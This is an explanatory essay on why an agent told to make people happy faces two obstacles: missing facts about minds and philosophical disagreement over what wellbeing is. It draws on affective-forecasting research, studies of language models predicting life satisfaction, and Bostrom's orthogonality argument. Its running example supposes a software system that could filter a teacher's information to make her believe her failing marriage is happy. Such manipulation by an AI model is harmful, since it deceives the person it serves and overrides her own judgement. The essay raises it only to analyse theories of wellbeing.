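# Missing facts about minds and disagreement about what wellbeing is: two obstacles to pursuing happiness as a goal

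## What a goal of making people happy asks of an agent

Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" to mean anything that chooses actions in order to bring something about, such as a person, a charity or a piece of software. An agent that aims to make other people happy can fail because it knows too little about how human minds work, or because nobody has settled what "happy" or "well off" should mean as a target. Research in psychology can supply missing facts about minds. But philosophers have argued since Plato about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and they still disagree about cases in which nobody disputes the psychology. The difference between these obstacles matters in writing on artificial intelligence (AI), where happiness is a stock example of a goal and authors ask how well a machine could pursue one goal rather than another.

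Suppose a school board asks a software system to improve one teacher's wellbeing. She teaches chemistry at a school an hour's drive from home, sleeps about five hours a night and worries about her marriage. She is right to worry. Her husband stopped caring for her years ago and stays because leaving would be a nuisance. The system can find her another job or arrange a move to a house near her present school. It can also change her beliefs by filtering the information that reaches her and supplying reassuring evidence until she believes the marriage is happy.

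Some of the questions that bear on the choice look like ordinary research questions:

- Will she sleep better with a ten-minute drive to work?
- If she feels relief, will it last beyond the first term?
- Would she miss her present pupils more than she now expects to?
- How likely is she to discover the deception, and how would she take it?

Someone who watched her for long enough, or watched enough people like her, could answer these. The answers might come slowly and cost a good deal, and they would be probabilities. Still, it is clear what sort of evidence would help. That is much less clear here:

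- If she never finds out, does the comforting false belief make her better off?
- She wants to go on teaching where she is, though she would feel calmer elsewhere. Does getting what she wants count in her favour, over and above how she feels?
- Is an honest friendship good for her even in a year when she neither wants nor enjoys it?

A sleep tracker and a mood diary would show that the deceived teacher is calm. Two people could accept every entry and still disagree about whether she is better off, because one thinks calm is what matters and the other thinks a woman whose marriage is a pretence is doing badly however she feels. Their disagreement need not be about whether the system may deceive her, since someone can find the deception outrageous and still think it turned out to be good for her.

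### Happiness, wellbeing and accounts of wellbeing

Part of the trouble is that the word "happiness" has two uses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates. In the first, happiness is a state of mind, and calling the teacher happy describes her psychology, much as calling her depressed would. In the second, a happy life is one that goes well for the person leading it, so calling her life happy is a value judgement. The entry's example is Genghis Khan. Two people who agree about everything that went on in his head may still disagree about whether he had a happy life, because one thinks that getting what you want is what matters and the other thinks that a life of evildoing is a poor one.

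"Happiness" here has the psychological sense of a condition such as a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling. "Wellbeing" means what is non-instrumentally good for a person, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the usual philosophical meaning. "Non-instrumentally" excludes things that are good only as a means, like the teacher's salary. "Good for a person" distinguishes wellbeing from moral goodness, since an honest act may be admirable and leave the honest person worse off. Whether happiness is all there is to wellbeing is disputed. The everyday concept of happiness seems to mix the psychological with the evaluative, according to a survey by Phillips, Misenheimer and colleagues that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Happiness* mentions. A school board that types "make her happy" may therefore have asked for either,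 or for a blend its members have never specified.

An account of wellbeing is a theory of what wellbeing consists in, not what causes it. Most people who say "happiness is being with good friends" mean that friends tend to make us happy, and they take for granted what being happy is. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted the accounts into three families, and most philosophers still use his grouping. According to hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. On a desire-satisfaction account, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled, whether or not she ever feels or learns of it. On an objective-list account, some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

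The grouping has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it reflects the history of the debate and can hide other ways of dividing the field. Many saw the debate as a contest between hedonists and everyone else until desire accounts gained ground in the later nineteenth century. The grouping is adequate here because the three families disagree about cases like the teacher's comforting illusion.

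In many other cases the theories of wellbeing agree. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a short guide from a group that looks for the most effective ways to raise wellbeing, points out that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. If a shorter drive cures the teacher's insomnia and takes away nothing she cares about, an agent can recommend it without choosing between hedonism and its rivals. How reassuring this is depends on what the agent can do. A human adviser who can only suggest a change of job will mostly deal with cases where the theories agree. A system that can edit the teacher's beliefs can make her calm without the affection that would normally calm her, and then it matters a great deal which theory is right.

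### Where the two obstacles lie

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A world model here means an agent's general knowledge of how things are and what would follow from its actions. Engineers use the term in several narrower ways. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

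Zhu's mathematical set-up helps to show where the two obstacles sit. At each moment the environment is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. The next state s′ then follows with a probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent usually does not see the state itself, only observations that depend on it. A task g comes with a reward function r_g(s, a), which gives a number to each combination of state and action. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions in the light of what it has observed so far, that makes the expected total of those numbers as large as possible:

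maximise E[ r_g(s_0, a_0) + r_g(s_1, a_1) + … + r_g(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ]

where T is the number of steps.

In the teacher's case, the probabilities p include how likely she is to be sleeping well in March if she moves house in January. Her mind is part of the state, and the agent has to infer it from her messages, sleep record and answers to questions. The reward function specifies how good for her a given March would be, including one in which she is calm and deceived. Better estimates of p and better inferences about her state do not determine which reward function to write.

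Zhu assumes that the reward function is given, and notes in a footnote that designing one is an important engineering problem, with a robot's task success, execution time, energy use and safety as examples. This simplification is reasonable for a robot that clears tables. But when the task is to improve somebody's wellbeing, the reward function is in effect a numerical account of wellbeing, so taking it as given skips the disputed question of what wellbeing is.

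The factual obstacle is that the agent lacks facts about minds that it needs to pursue wellbeing, even after someone has decided what counts as wellbeing. The conceptual obstacle is that people disagree about what should count as wellbeing, and they could still disagree if they knew all the facts about minds.

Theory gives some reason to expect a capable agent to make progress on the first obstacle, missing facts about minds. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it keeps its regret within a bound across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. Regret is the gap between how well an agent does and how well it could have done. But the goals in the proof are of the form "steer the environment into this state", and the agent can observe the whole state. Nobody can observe the whole of a teacher's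 mind, so the theorem does not strictly apply to her. It also doesn't establish which of her possible states are good, because it starts from agents whose goals somebody has already specified.

### Why the question arose in writing on AI

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued against relying on greater intelligence to give a machine the right goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and an agent can use that skill for any end. His examples are machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to fill the future with paperclips. He adds that goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like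 set of values.

The "more or less" covers several caveats. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would require a lot of memory. An agent may only count as having a goal if the goal is integrated with how it makes decisions, which also takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, and does not claim that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

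One further qualification bears directly on wellbeing. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts, and even that anyone who fully grasped them would feel moved to act on them. The thesis could survive this, he argues, because a superb planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp such facts. The same reasoning carries over to facts about what is good for a person, if there are any. The thesis leaves room for a brilliant agent that never learns which account of wellbeing is correct, and for another that learns it and is indifferent. (Some writers defend a stronger form of the thesis, on which pursuing a strange goal is no harder for an intelligent agent than the goal's own task makes it. With happiness as the goal, one would first have to say what the task is.)

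Somebody has to give an agent its goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants a "seed AI", an early system that will go on to improve itself, to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that scores every possible world in proportion to the happiness in it. But no programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, so the programmer must define it. Defining it in other abstract words, such as "the enjoyment of our human potential", only postpones the work, because the definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

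People usually read this passage as being about definition, and rightly, but it also raises a problem of knowledge, because the function has to score worlds by the happiness in them. Even if every philosopher agreed that wellbeing is pleasure minus pain, and someone wrote that down in flawless code, the machine would still have to work out how much pleasure and pain the teacher would feel if she moved, and how much if she stayed. And a programmer who had a complete forecast of her feelings, beliefs and desires in every possible world still wouldn't know from it which of them to add up.

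The passage also raises a third difficulty, separate from both, which is turning an idea into code. A commenter on *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on the book, distinguished working out what we want, writing it down formally, and making it what motivates the machine. The conceptual obstacle is part of the first task. Bostrom's remarks about registers concern the second, which has changed since 2014 because large language models now learn the ordinary use of "happiness" from enormous amounts of text. The same post reprints an objection from Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom had overstated the difficulty. Davis argued that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, so understanding human ethics should be one of the easier problems in AI. He may well be right, and a similar argument would give the machine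 a good grasp of what people consider a happy life. But it would then have learned facts about human opinion, including the fact that people disagree.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, noticed this gap in the programmer's story. Philosophers cannot agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract words, let alone in code. He also denied that happiness is special in this way. "Maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts when it could never hold paper. A factory owner can settle these questions by decree and get a perfectly good goal, even if it differs slightly from her neighbour's. A programmer can likewise decree that comfort is what counts, but the teacher's sister may still object that the machine is pursuing the wrong thing, and the decree gives her no reason to withdraw the objection.

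Petersen's more troubling point is that there is no sharp line between working out one's final ends and finding means to a fixed but vague end. When Scrooge came to prefer warm company to money, he may have changed his final goal, or he may have learned a better way to the happiness he had wanted all along. If the line is blurred in his case, some questions about the teacher will be hard to assign to either obstacle. Others will be easier, such as whether she will sleep better, which is a matter of fact on anyone's view.

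The two obstacles call for different remedies, and a claim about an agent's abilities can rest on either. Someone might say that a machine would be worse at making people happy than at making paperclips because it does not understand happiness. If the machine lacks knowledge of psychology, it could study. But it may instead lack an answer to the question of what makes the teacher better off. Her doctors, her friends and philosophers have no agreed answer either, so it is unclear whether the complaint is about the machine's competence at all.

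## Facts about minds that would be missing even with an agreed target

Suppose the school board ends the argument about wellbeing by decree. The system must make the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling across the teacher's life as favourable as it can, and nothing else counts. The board need not believe in hedonism to do this. It only needs a fixed target. Let h_t stand for how pleasant her feeling is at moment t, with a minus sign when the feeling is unpleasant. The value of moving house is then

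(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T if she moves) − (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T if she stays)

where T is the last moment of her life. The rule is definite, and the system cannot yet fill in a single term of it.

The system lacks four kinds of fact about the teacher. The first is what she feels now, such as whether she is wretched or only tired. The second is what causes the feeling, which could be the drive, the marriage or a difficult class. The third is how her feelings will change after the move, since people get used to a great deal, a process psychologists call adaptation. The fourth is how closely she resembles other people. For example, the drive that wears out most commuters may be the one quiet hour of her day.

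Adaptation has a large effect on the answer because the target is a sum over a whole life. Suppose the move lifts her feelings by 2 points at first. If 90 per cent of the lift remains from each month to the next, the total is about 20 points (2 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). If only half remains each month, the total is 4, so an adviser who predicts her first week perfectly could still misjudge the total by a factor of five.

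### What someone feels now

The most direct way to learn how people feel is to ask them often. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, sent 209 adults in Australia nine short surveys a day for a week. Each time, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how relaxed, excited, sad or anxious they felt at that moment. They completed about 71 per cent of the surveys, which is a good rate for 63 in a week. But the missed surveys may not be random, because someone in the middle of a row with her husband is unlikely to stop and rate her irritation.

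Many surveys ask only one question about life as a whole, and the answer may depend on what came just before it. *Priming and communication* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1988) reports a well-known experiment on how a question about dating affected 360 undergraduates' answers about their satisfaction with life. When the life question came first, the two answers had a weak negative correlation. When the dating question came first, the correlation was strongly positive, according to the teaching site 1cademy. The usual explanation is that the dating question brings dating to mind, and students then draw on it when they judge their lives.

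Conversational habits complicate this, because a woman who has just described her marriage may take "and how is your life?" to mean the rest of her life, and leave the marriage out. *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (1987) describes three earlier experiments by the same three psychologists on when a preceding question pulls the general answer towards it and when it pushes the answer away.

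Effects of that size do not seem to be normal. If they were, an agent could raise the teacher's reported satisfaction by rearranging a questionnaire. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who published a meta-analysis of such studies with Oishi in 2005, writes on his blog Replication Index that other researchers found much weaker order effects, often too weak to tell from chance. In another post there, he describes the effect of earlier questions as small and inconsistent across studies. Schimmack is not neutral, since he is a critic of Strack and Schwarz's pessimism about these surveys. But anyone can check how much question order matters by running the survey in both orders on enough people.

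Such surveys also pose a problem for the board because a judgement about one's life isn't a feeling. Schimmack argues, again on Replication Index, that measures of feeling and measures of life satisfaction reflect different conceptions of wellbeing, and that researchers should treat them as distinct. The teacher might rate her life 8 out of 10 because she is proud of her work, yet spend most evenings anxious. If the target is how people feel, her rating is only indirect evidence of it.

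### What causes a feeling, and how long it lasts

The system could also ask the teacher how the move would make her feel. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* reports that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. It is harder to predict how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 571 students at the University of Texas at Austin to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a romantic breakup also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and their forecasts averaged 3.89. The 36 students who had been through a breakup within the past two months averaged 5.42, slightly above the 5.27 that the forecasters reported for their current happiness. Students without a partner were much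 more accurate in predicting how happy a relationship would make them. Their forecasts averaged 5.79, and students in relationships of up to six months averaged 5.91.

This study did not follow individuals through a breakup, and some of the 36 had presumably ended the relationship themselves. Gilbert and colleagues raised this worry themselves and turned to an event that hardly anyone chooses, being refused tenure (a permanent university post). Assistant professors expected their happiness to average 3.42 over the five years after a refusal and 5.90 over the five years after a success. Among former assistant professors whose decisions had come within the past five years, those refused tenure averaged 4.71 and those granted it averaged 5.24. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers advised caution because only seven people had been refused that recently. The study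 could easily have missed a real and lasting disappointment. It better supports the narrower claim that professors expected a bigger difference than their colleagues reported.

Gilbert and colleagues blamed what they call the psychological immune system, the excuses and reinterpretations people use to make bad news hurt less. People mostly don't notice it working, so they leave it out of their forecasts. Another cause is that people imagine the event alone and forget that the rest of life goes on around it. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) asked 88 football fans at two Virginia universities to predict how happy they would be in the days after a match. About half first filled in an hour-by-hour diary of how they would spend a day that week. These fans predicted that the result would affect them less over the three days after the match than the other fans did.

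The main criticism of this research is that forecasters may have misread the question. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that when people have just imagined an event and are asked "In general, how happy will you feel?", they predict how they will feel when they think about the event. They tested this with the 2008 American presidential election. Student supporters of John McCain predicted that their happiness would be about 3 out of 9 if Barack Obama won. After he won, those who rated their happiness in general gave much higher scores, which is the familiar error, but those who rated their happiness about his election gave scores close to the predictions. Across supporters of both candidates, forecasts correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the result and at only 0.30 with later general happiness.

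Levine and colleagues also asked a separate group how they understood the general question. At least three quarters thought it was about the election. The researchers then pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. People overestimated their feelings by about 0.8 standard deviations when the later question was general and came after a delay, but the average error was practically zero when the question was about the event and came immediately.

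Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* that the pooled analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after the exclusions and recoding their critics wanted. The misunderstanding can't explain every error, though. In the experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, participants made offers for dividing something and overestimated how strongly they would feel about the acceptance or rejection itself, by a little under half a standard deviation.

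Whether people lack self-knowledge or misread a question matters a great deal to psychologists, but either one causes trouble for the board's system. Its target is the teacher's feelings in general, including the hours when she is marking homework and not thinking about her new house. If she answers with how she will feel while admiring the kitchen, her number doesn't measure that target, however well she knows herself. The remedy does depend on the cause. Misread questions need better wording, and Levine and colleagues showed that it helps. When students first answered two questions that separated their feelings about an exam grade from their overall mood, their forecast for a disappointing grade rose from 4.33 to 5.14 out of 9.

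Better wording does not remove the problem of adaptation. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) asked 643 students to predict their feelings about an exam grade and 706 Americans to predict theirs about the 2016 election. They measured separately how strong the feeling would be, how often it would occur and how much it would affect mood. People predicted strength most accurately. They overestimated the effect on mood, increasingly so as time passed. So the teacher may describe her delight at the new house quite accurately and still predict her mood the following spring poorly.

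Everyday forecasts are less dramatic. In the study with the sliders, Moeck and colleagues had participants predict each evening how they would feel the next day. On average people expected their unpleasant feelings to be about 6 points stronger out of 100 than they were in the moment, and their pleasant ones about 3 points stronger. Another 69 people predicted, each morning for two weeks, how bad the event they least looked forward to would make them feel, and overshot by 0.16 on a five-point scale. Moeck and colleagues call the errors small. That description fits a single day better than a week. Forecasts of unpleasant feeling for the coming week averaged 39.7, against 23.7 in the momentary ratings. (The gap was about half as large against what people remembered at the end of the week.)

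An agent could use such forecasts without taking them at face value. When people predicted 10 points more unpleasant feeling than usual for them, they felt about 2.5 points more the next day. The forecasts tended to get the direction right but overstate the size, so a system with enough past forecasts from the teacher could learn how far to discount a new one.

### How people differ, and what language models can predict

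Averages from other people can't replace facts about this teacher. In Moeck and colleagues' ratings, differences between people accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in momentary unpleasant feeling, although some of that may come from differences in how people use a slider. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text about other people's lives, so one might hope that a system built on one already has much of what it needs.

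*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries, who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. Four models predicted each person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, from a written profile with details such as age, education, job, health, income, country and sense of freedom. The average error was 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B, 1.80 for Gemma 3 27B, and in between for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ordinary linear regression had an average error of 1.37.

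The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the researchers fitted the regression to 80 per cent of the survey and tested it on the rest, while nobody had tuned the models for the task. But it also shows how useful some 51,000 real answers are. An error of 1.37 points is large for anyone who wants to advise one person. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that unemployment or marriage changes life satisfaction by about 0.4 points. A predictor that is typically off by more than three times as much can't establish from a profile whether this teacher is coping.

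The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the people a wellbeing programme would most need to find. They also varied by country. Once income, health and similar factors were accounted for, real differences between countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The differences the models predicted were mostly within half a point. They overestimated satisfaction in countries like Ethiopia and Zimbabwe and underestimated it in Mexico and Colombia. The models gave too little weight to a sense of freedom, and three of the four gave too much to education.

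Pataranutaporn and colleagues trace part of this to training text, which comes mostly from rich countries with good internet access. They also suspect that the models rely on similarity of wording, and they tested this with fake papers reporting, for instance, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. Three of the models then gave intermediate scores to people with in-between habits, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. The researchers' conclusion that the models lack conceptual understanding seems too strong, because someone whose only evidence about mythical companions was two papers could sensibly guess that similar companions have similar effects.

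When the researchers corrected Claude by telling it that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people in most other parts of the world, its predictions for the region moved closer to the survey results, though a gap remained. Its predictions for countries the correction did not cover also changed.

All four of those models are now old. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether the predictions of six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, vary as much as people do, using 93,901 respondents from 66 countries and territories. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's life satisfaction averaged 2.17 points. For the models' predictions it was between 0.86 and 1.64, which is 24 to 60 per cent smaller. The models did reproduce the rise in average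 satisfaction with income, though somewhat too steeply, and much of the tendency for satisfaction to vary more within poorer groups than within richer ones.

It would be a mistake to read the missing spread as a straightforward measure of ignorance. Let S be a person's satisfaction and X the profile that the model receives. Statisticians split the variance of S like this:

Var(S) = Var(E[S | X]) + E[Var(S | X)]

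The first term on the right is the variation that the profile accounts for, and the second is the variation among people with identical profiles. An ideal forecaster that predicts the average for each profile reproduces only the first. If profiles accounted for 30 per cent of the variance, its predictions would have a standard deviation of 2.17 × √0.3, or about 1.19, which is 45 per cent too low even though the forecaster made no avoidable mistake. So a model whose predictions are more spread out is not necessarily better informed. The missing spread becomes harmful when somebody treats the predictions as a substitute for a real population and counts the miserable people, because the count will probably be too low. Fuller profiles are the obvious remedy, and Powdthavee cites earlier work in which richer information about each person recovered much of the missing variation.

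The board faces a larger gap, because these tests cover only how satisfied a person with a given profile is, while the system must know how the teacher would feel if something in her life changed. Powdthavee came closer to testing this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 the profiles of 2,000 respondents with each of the ten possible income levels in turn. Higher incomes strongly raised the predicted satisfaction. But no survey records how satisfied those 2,000 people would have been on a different income, so there is no way to check these predictions.

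### What other targets would require

If the board had required a desire-satisfaction account instead, the system would have to find out what the teacher wants, how much she wants it, and whether she has it. Even a complete mood diary could leave it unclear whether she has what she wants. She wants her husband to love her, and whether he does depends on his state of mind, which the sliders on her phone don't record.

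Finding out what she wants takes more than listing her wishes. Wilson and colleagues use the word "miswanting" for cases in which people like or dislike an event less than they thought they would. Suppose she wants to become head of department but would find the job dull. The system must determine whether she wants the post for itself or only for the happiness she expects from it, because in the second case the post alone would not give her what she was after. It must also track changes in desires, which may not show in people's feelings. A year after being refused tenure, two professors could be equally cheerful at every moment, although one has talked himself out of wanting it and the other is cheerful by nature and wants it as badly as ever.

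An objective-list account that names friendship, knowledge and achievement requires different facts again. The system would need to know whether her closest friend would come over at midnight if she rang, whether her beliefs about her marriage are true, and whether her pupils understand chemistry better because of her. Some of these are easier to check than a feeling, since a school keeps exam results, and some are not about her mind at all. A system that could forecast her moods perfectly would have little of this information. The choice of account therefore affects both which facts are missing and how hard they are to get.

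### Where measurement runs into limits

In each of these cases, it is clear what evidence would help. Researchers can sample feelings more often, follow the same people for longer, and survey countries that are poorly covered in the training text. Money is one obstacle. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that good national surveys are expensive and sometimes unavailable in poorer countries, and that people without internet access and linguistic minorities are probably underrepresented even in the survey they used.

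Causes are harder to study than levels, because the most reliable method is to change something for people chosen at random, which is not always ethical. An education authority could offer transfers by lottery to teachers who want a shorter drive and compare winners with losers, but it would be wrong for researchers to break up marriages that way. Even a perfect experiment gives only averages over groups. If the teacher moves, nobody can observe the year she would have had by staying, so one of the two sums the board asked for will always be an estimate.

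Privacy also limits what the system can learn. To find out whether the teacher's husband loves her, it might have to read his messages, which he has not agreed to. Close observation can also change what it is meant to record. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the psychological immune system may stop working when someone examines it openly. If the system asked the teacher every evening whether she really liked the new school or was just making the best of it, it might get an accurate answer but leave her feeling worse.

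## Three accounts of wellbeing that still differ when every psychological fact is known

Suppose the school board's system overcomes all of these limits and has complete data on the teacher's mind, now and in the future, without disturbing her. The data include how every year would feel if she moved and if she stayed. The board has decreed that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings count, so the system can now add them up and compare the two choices. But the decree itself is no reason to accept that standard. A board in the next town could decree that her desires count instead, and might get the opposite answer from the same data.

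The fixed-facts test uses this idea to tell the two obstacles apart. When people disagree about who is better off, we imagine that they all know and accept every psychological fact about the case, along with any other plain facts that matter, such as whether a husband is faithful. If they would then agree, their disagreement was factual. If they would still disagree, the remaining question is conceptual.

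The facts given in the test can't include "this life is better for her", because that would stipulate the answer. People also have to believe the facts. Someone who is told that a machine never breaks down, but still expects it to, is judging a different case.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

Heathwood's *Welfare* (2010) sets out the simplest form of hedonism in three claims. Every pleasure is good in itself for the person who feels it, and every pain is bad. How good or bad it is depends on its intensity and how long it lasts. The value of a life is its balance of pleasure over pain. The board's sum is calculated this way. On this view, friendship, knowledge and success matter only through the feelings they produce. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, imagines an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years trying to find out what happened to a missing child and dies wrongly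 believing that she has solved the case. For a hedonist, the mistake does not reduce her wellbeing, because her life felt exactly as it would have if she had been right.

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, tended to treat it as a kind of sensation. But eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo don't seem to have any one sensation in common. Other hedonists therefore treat pleasure as an attitude of enjoying something or being pleased about it. The choice between these views can change how much wellbeing a hedonist attributes to someone. A runner near the end of a marathon may have almost no pleasant sensations and still be delighted to be finishing.

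John Stuart Mill changed hedonism in a different way, by holding that some pleasures are better in quality, so that no amount of basic animal pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why someone might want this. You can choose either 80 years of a fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster that feels a very faint pleasure but can live as long as you like. If the human life contains 50 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's a thousandth of a unit, the oyster's total pleasure overtakes the human's after four million years. Many people would still choose the human life. The usual objection to Mill is that if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, then something besides pleasantness has value, and he is no longer a hedonist.

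The best argument for hedonism is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. Hedonism also makes different goods comparable, at least in principle. A hedonist can weigh a gain in freedom against a gain in knowledge by comparing how each affects the person's pleasure and pain.

The most influential objection comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 described a machine that gives its user any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel, while she floats in a tank without knowing it. We can apply the fixed-facts test by comparing two whole lives. One woman really writes the novel and has real friends. Another has the same experiences from birth on a machine that never fails. They feel the same pleasures at the same moments, hold matching beliefs about their lives, and never find out anything that would upset them.

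Hedonists must say that the two women are equally well off. Desire theorists can say that the novelist is better off, provided both women want to write a novel and not just to feel as if they were writing one. Objective-list theorists also say that the novelist is better off, because she has friends and an achievement, which the woman in the tank lacks.

Some philosophers doubt that the psychological facts about the two women are the same. Externalists about the mind hold that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the person, so writing a novel and only seeming to write one could be different experiences even if nobody could tell them apart from the inside. A hedonist might try to use that difference to favour the novelist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if the outside world can change an experience in a way the person can't notice, it is unclear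 why it couldn't change the value of her life directly. People could also accept the externalist's extra fact and still disagree about whether it makes either woman better off.

A better reply for hedonists is to admit that the real life seems preferable and explain why it would seem so even if hedonism were true. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in a game or a book while checking whether they are enjoying it. Believing that achievement and friendship are valuable in themselves may therefore be a useful habit, and a hedonist can welcome the habit while denying the belief. This shows how the intuition could be mistaken. It doesn't show that it is mistaken, and someone who trusts the intuition can offer the simpler explanation that the woman in the tank is missing something. (Psychologists have also tested whether reactions to the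 machine come from a bias towards the status quo.)

### The happily deceived spouse

The experience machine changes many things at once, including whether the person does anything at all, so a deceived spouse is a clearer example. Suppose two men have identical experiences from their wedding day until they die. Both are cheerful, believe their wives adore them, and would be crushed to learn otherwise. The first man's wife does adore him. The second man's wife has a long affair and stays because the house is comfortable, but she treats him exactly as a loving wife would.

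For a hedonist, the husbands are equally well off. On the plain desire-satisfaction account, the second man is worse off because he wanted his wife's love and didn't have it. He is also worse off on most objective lists. Hooker's list, for example, includes important knowledge, and the second man is wrong about his wife. Hooker adds that knowing about oneself, or about things closely connected to oneself, can be a greater benefit than knowing general truths.

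This case also shows that the three families don't cover every account of wellbeing. L. W. Sumner held that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life that doesn't rest on fundamental errors about it. On his view, the second man is happy but lacks wellbeing. Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, uses a similar case of a wife deceived about her husband to argue that Parfit's threefold grouping is incomplete. He is right that Sumner's view doesn't fit well into the three families. But adding a fourth gives the two husbands' friends another account to disagree about without giving them any new facts to check.

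### Desire satisfaction and a stranger's recovery

The desire-satisfaction account needs a more exact statement than "getting what you want". In one simple version, each thing a person wants for its own sake has a strength s. Let f be 1 if the thing comes about and −1 if it doesn't. Her wellbeing is then

s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + … + s_n f_n

where n is the number of her desires. No term stands for a feeling of satisfaction. If she wants to feel satisfied, that is one more desire on the list. Nor does the sum include any measure of whether the things she wants are worth wanting.

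The restriction to things wanted for their own sake deals with cases like this one from *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014). A woman wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She has to cancel the trip, but it still snows, so she gets what she wanted without benefiting from it.

In a harder case, Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Many desire theorists respond to such cases by counting only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. Heathwood thinks the theory doesn't need this restriction. He argues that eating the pie is good for him in itself, but the illness that follows frustrates so many of his other desires that he is worse off overall.

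What a person would want if she were fully informed may also not benefit her as she is. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he had educated his palate, but that caviar would not benefit him now. Some theorists therefore ask what a fully informed version of the person would want for her as she is. This works only if the informed version wishes her well, which might not be so if that version despises her ignorance. Requiring the informed version to want what is good for her makes the account circular.

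Desire theorists also disagree about how to add desires up over a life. Parfit imagined being offered a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which you will always have. If every satisfied desire counts, this could be an excellent life, yet few people would accept the offer. Parfit concluded that we should instead count global desires, which are desires about the shape of one's whole life. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that theories equating wellbeing with life satisfaction, which are popular among social scientists, amount to this global desire theory. If so, a researcher who treats life satisfaction as wellbeing has already adopted one account of wellbeing, perhaps without meaning to.

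The main argument for all these versions is that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Heathwood's example is a climber who has little interest in pleasure and wants to climb the world's tallest peaks. It seems odd to tell her that her life is going badly for lack of enjoyment when she is getting everything she set out to get.

The same idea causes problems when a person cares about things beyond her own life. In an example from Parfit, you meet a stranger who is believed to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never meet him again or learn what happened to him. He recovers in one possible future and dies in another, but your own experiences and desires are exactly the same in both.

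On the unrestricted desire account, the stranger's recovery makes your life go better because you strongly wanted it. Hedonists say it makes no difference to your wellbeing. Objective-list theorists will normally agree, since the recovery gives you no friendship, knowledge or achievement.

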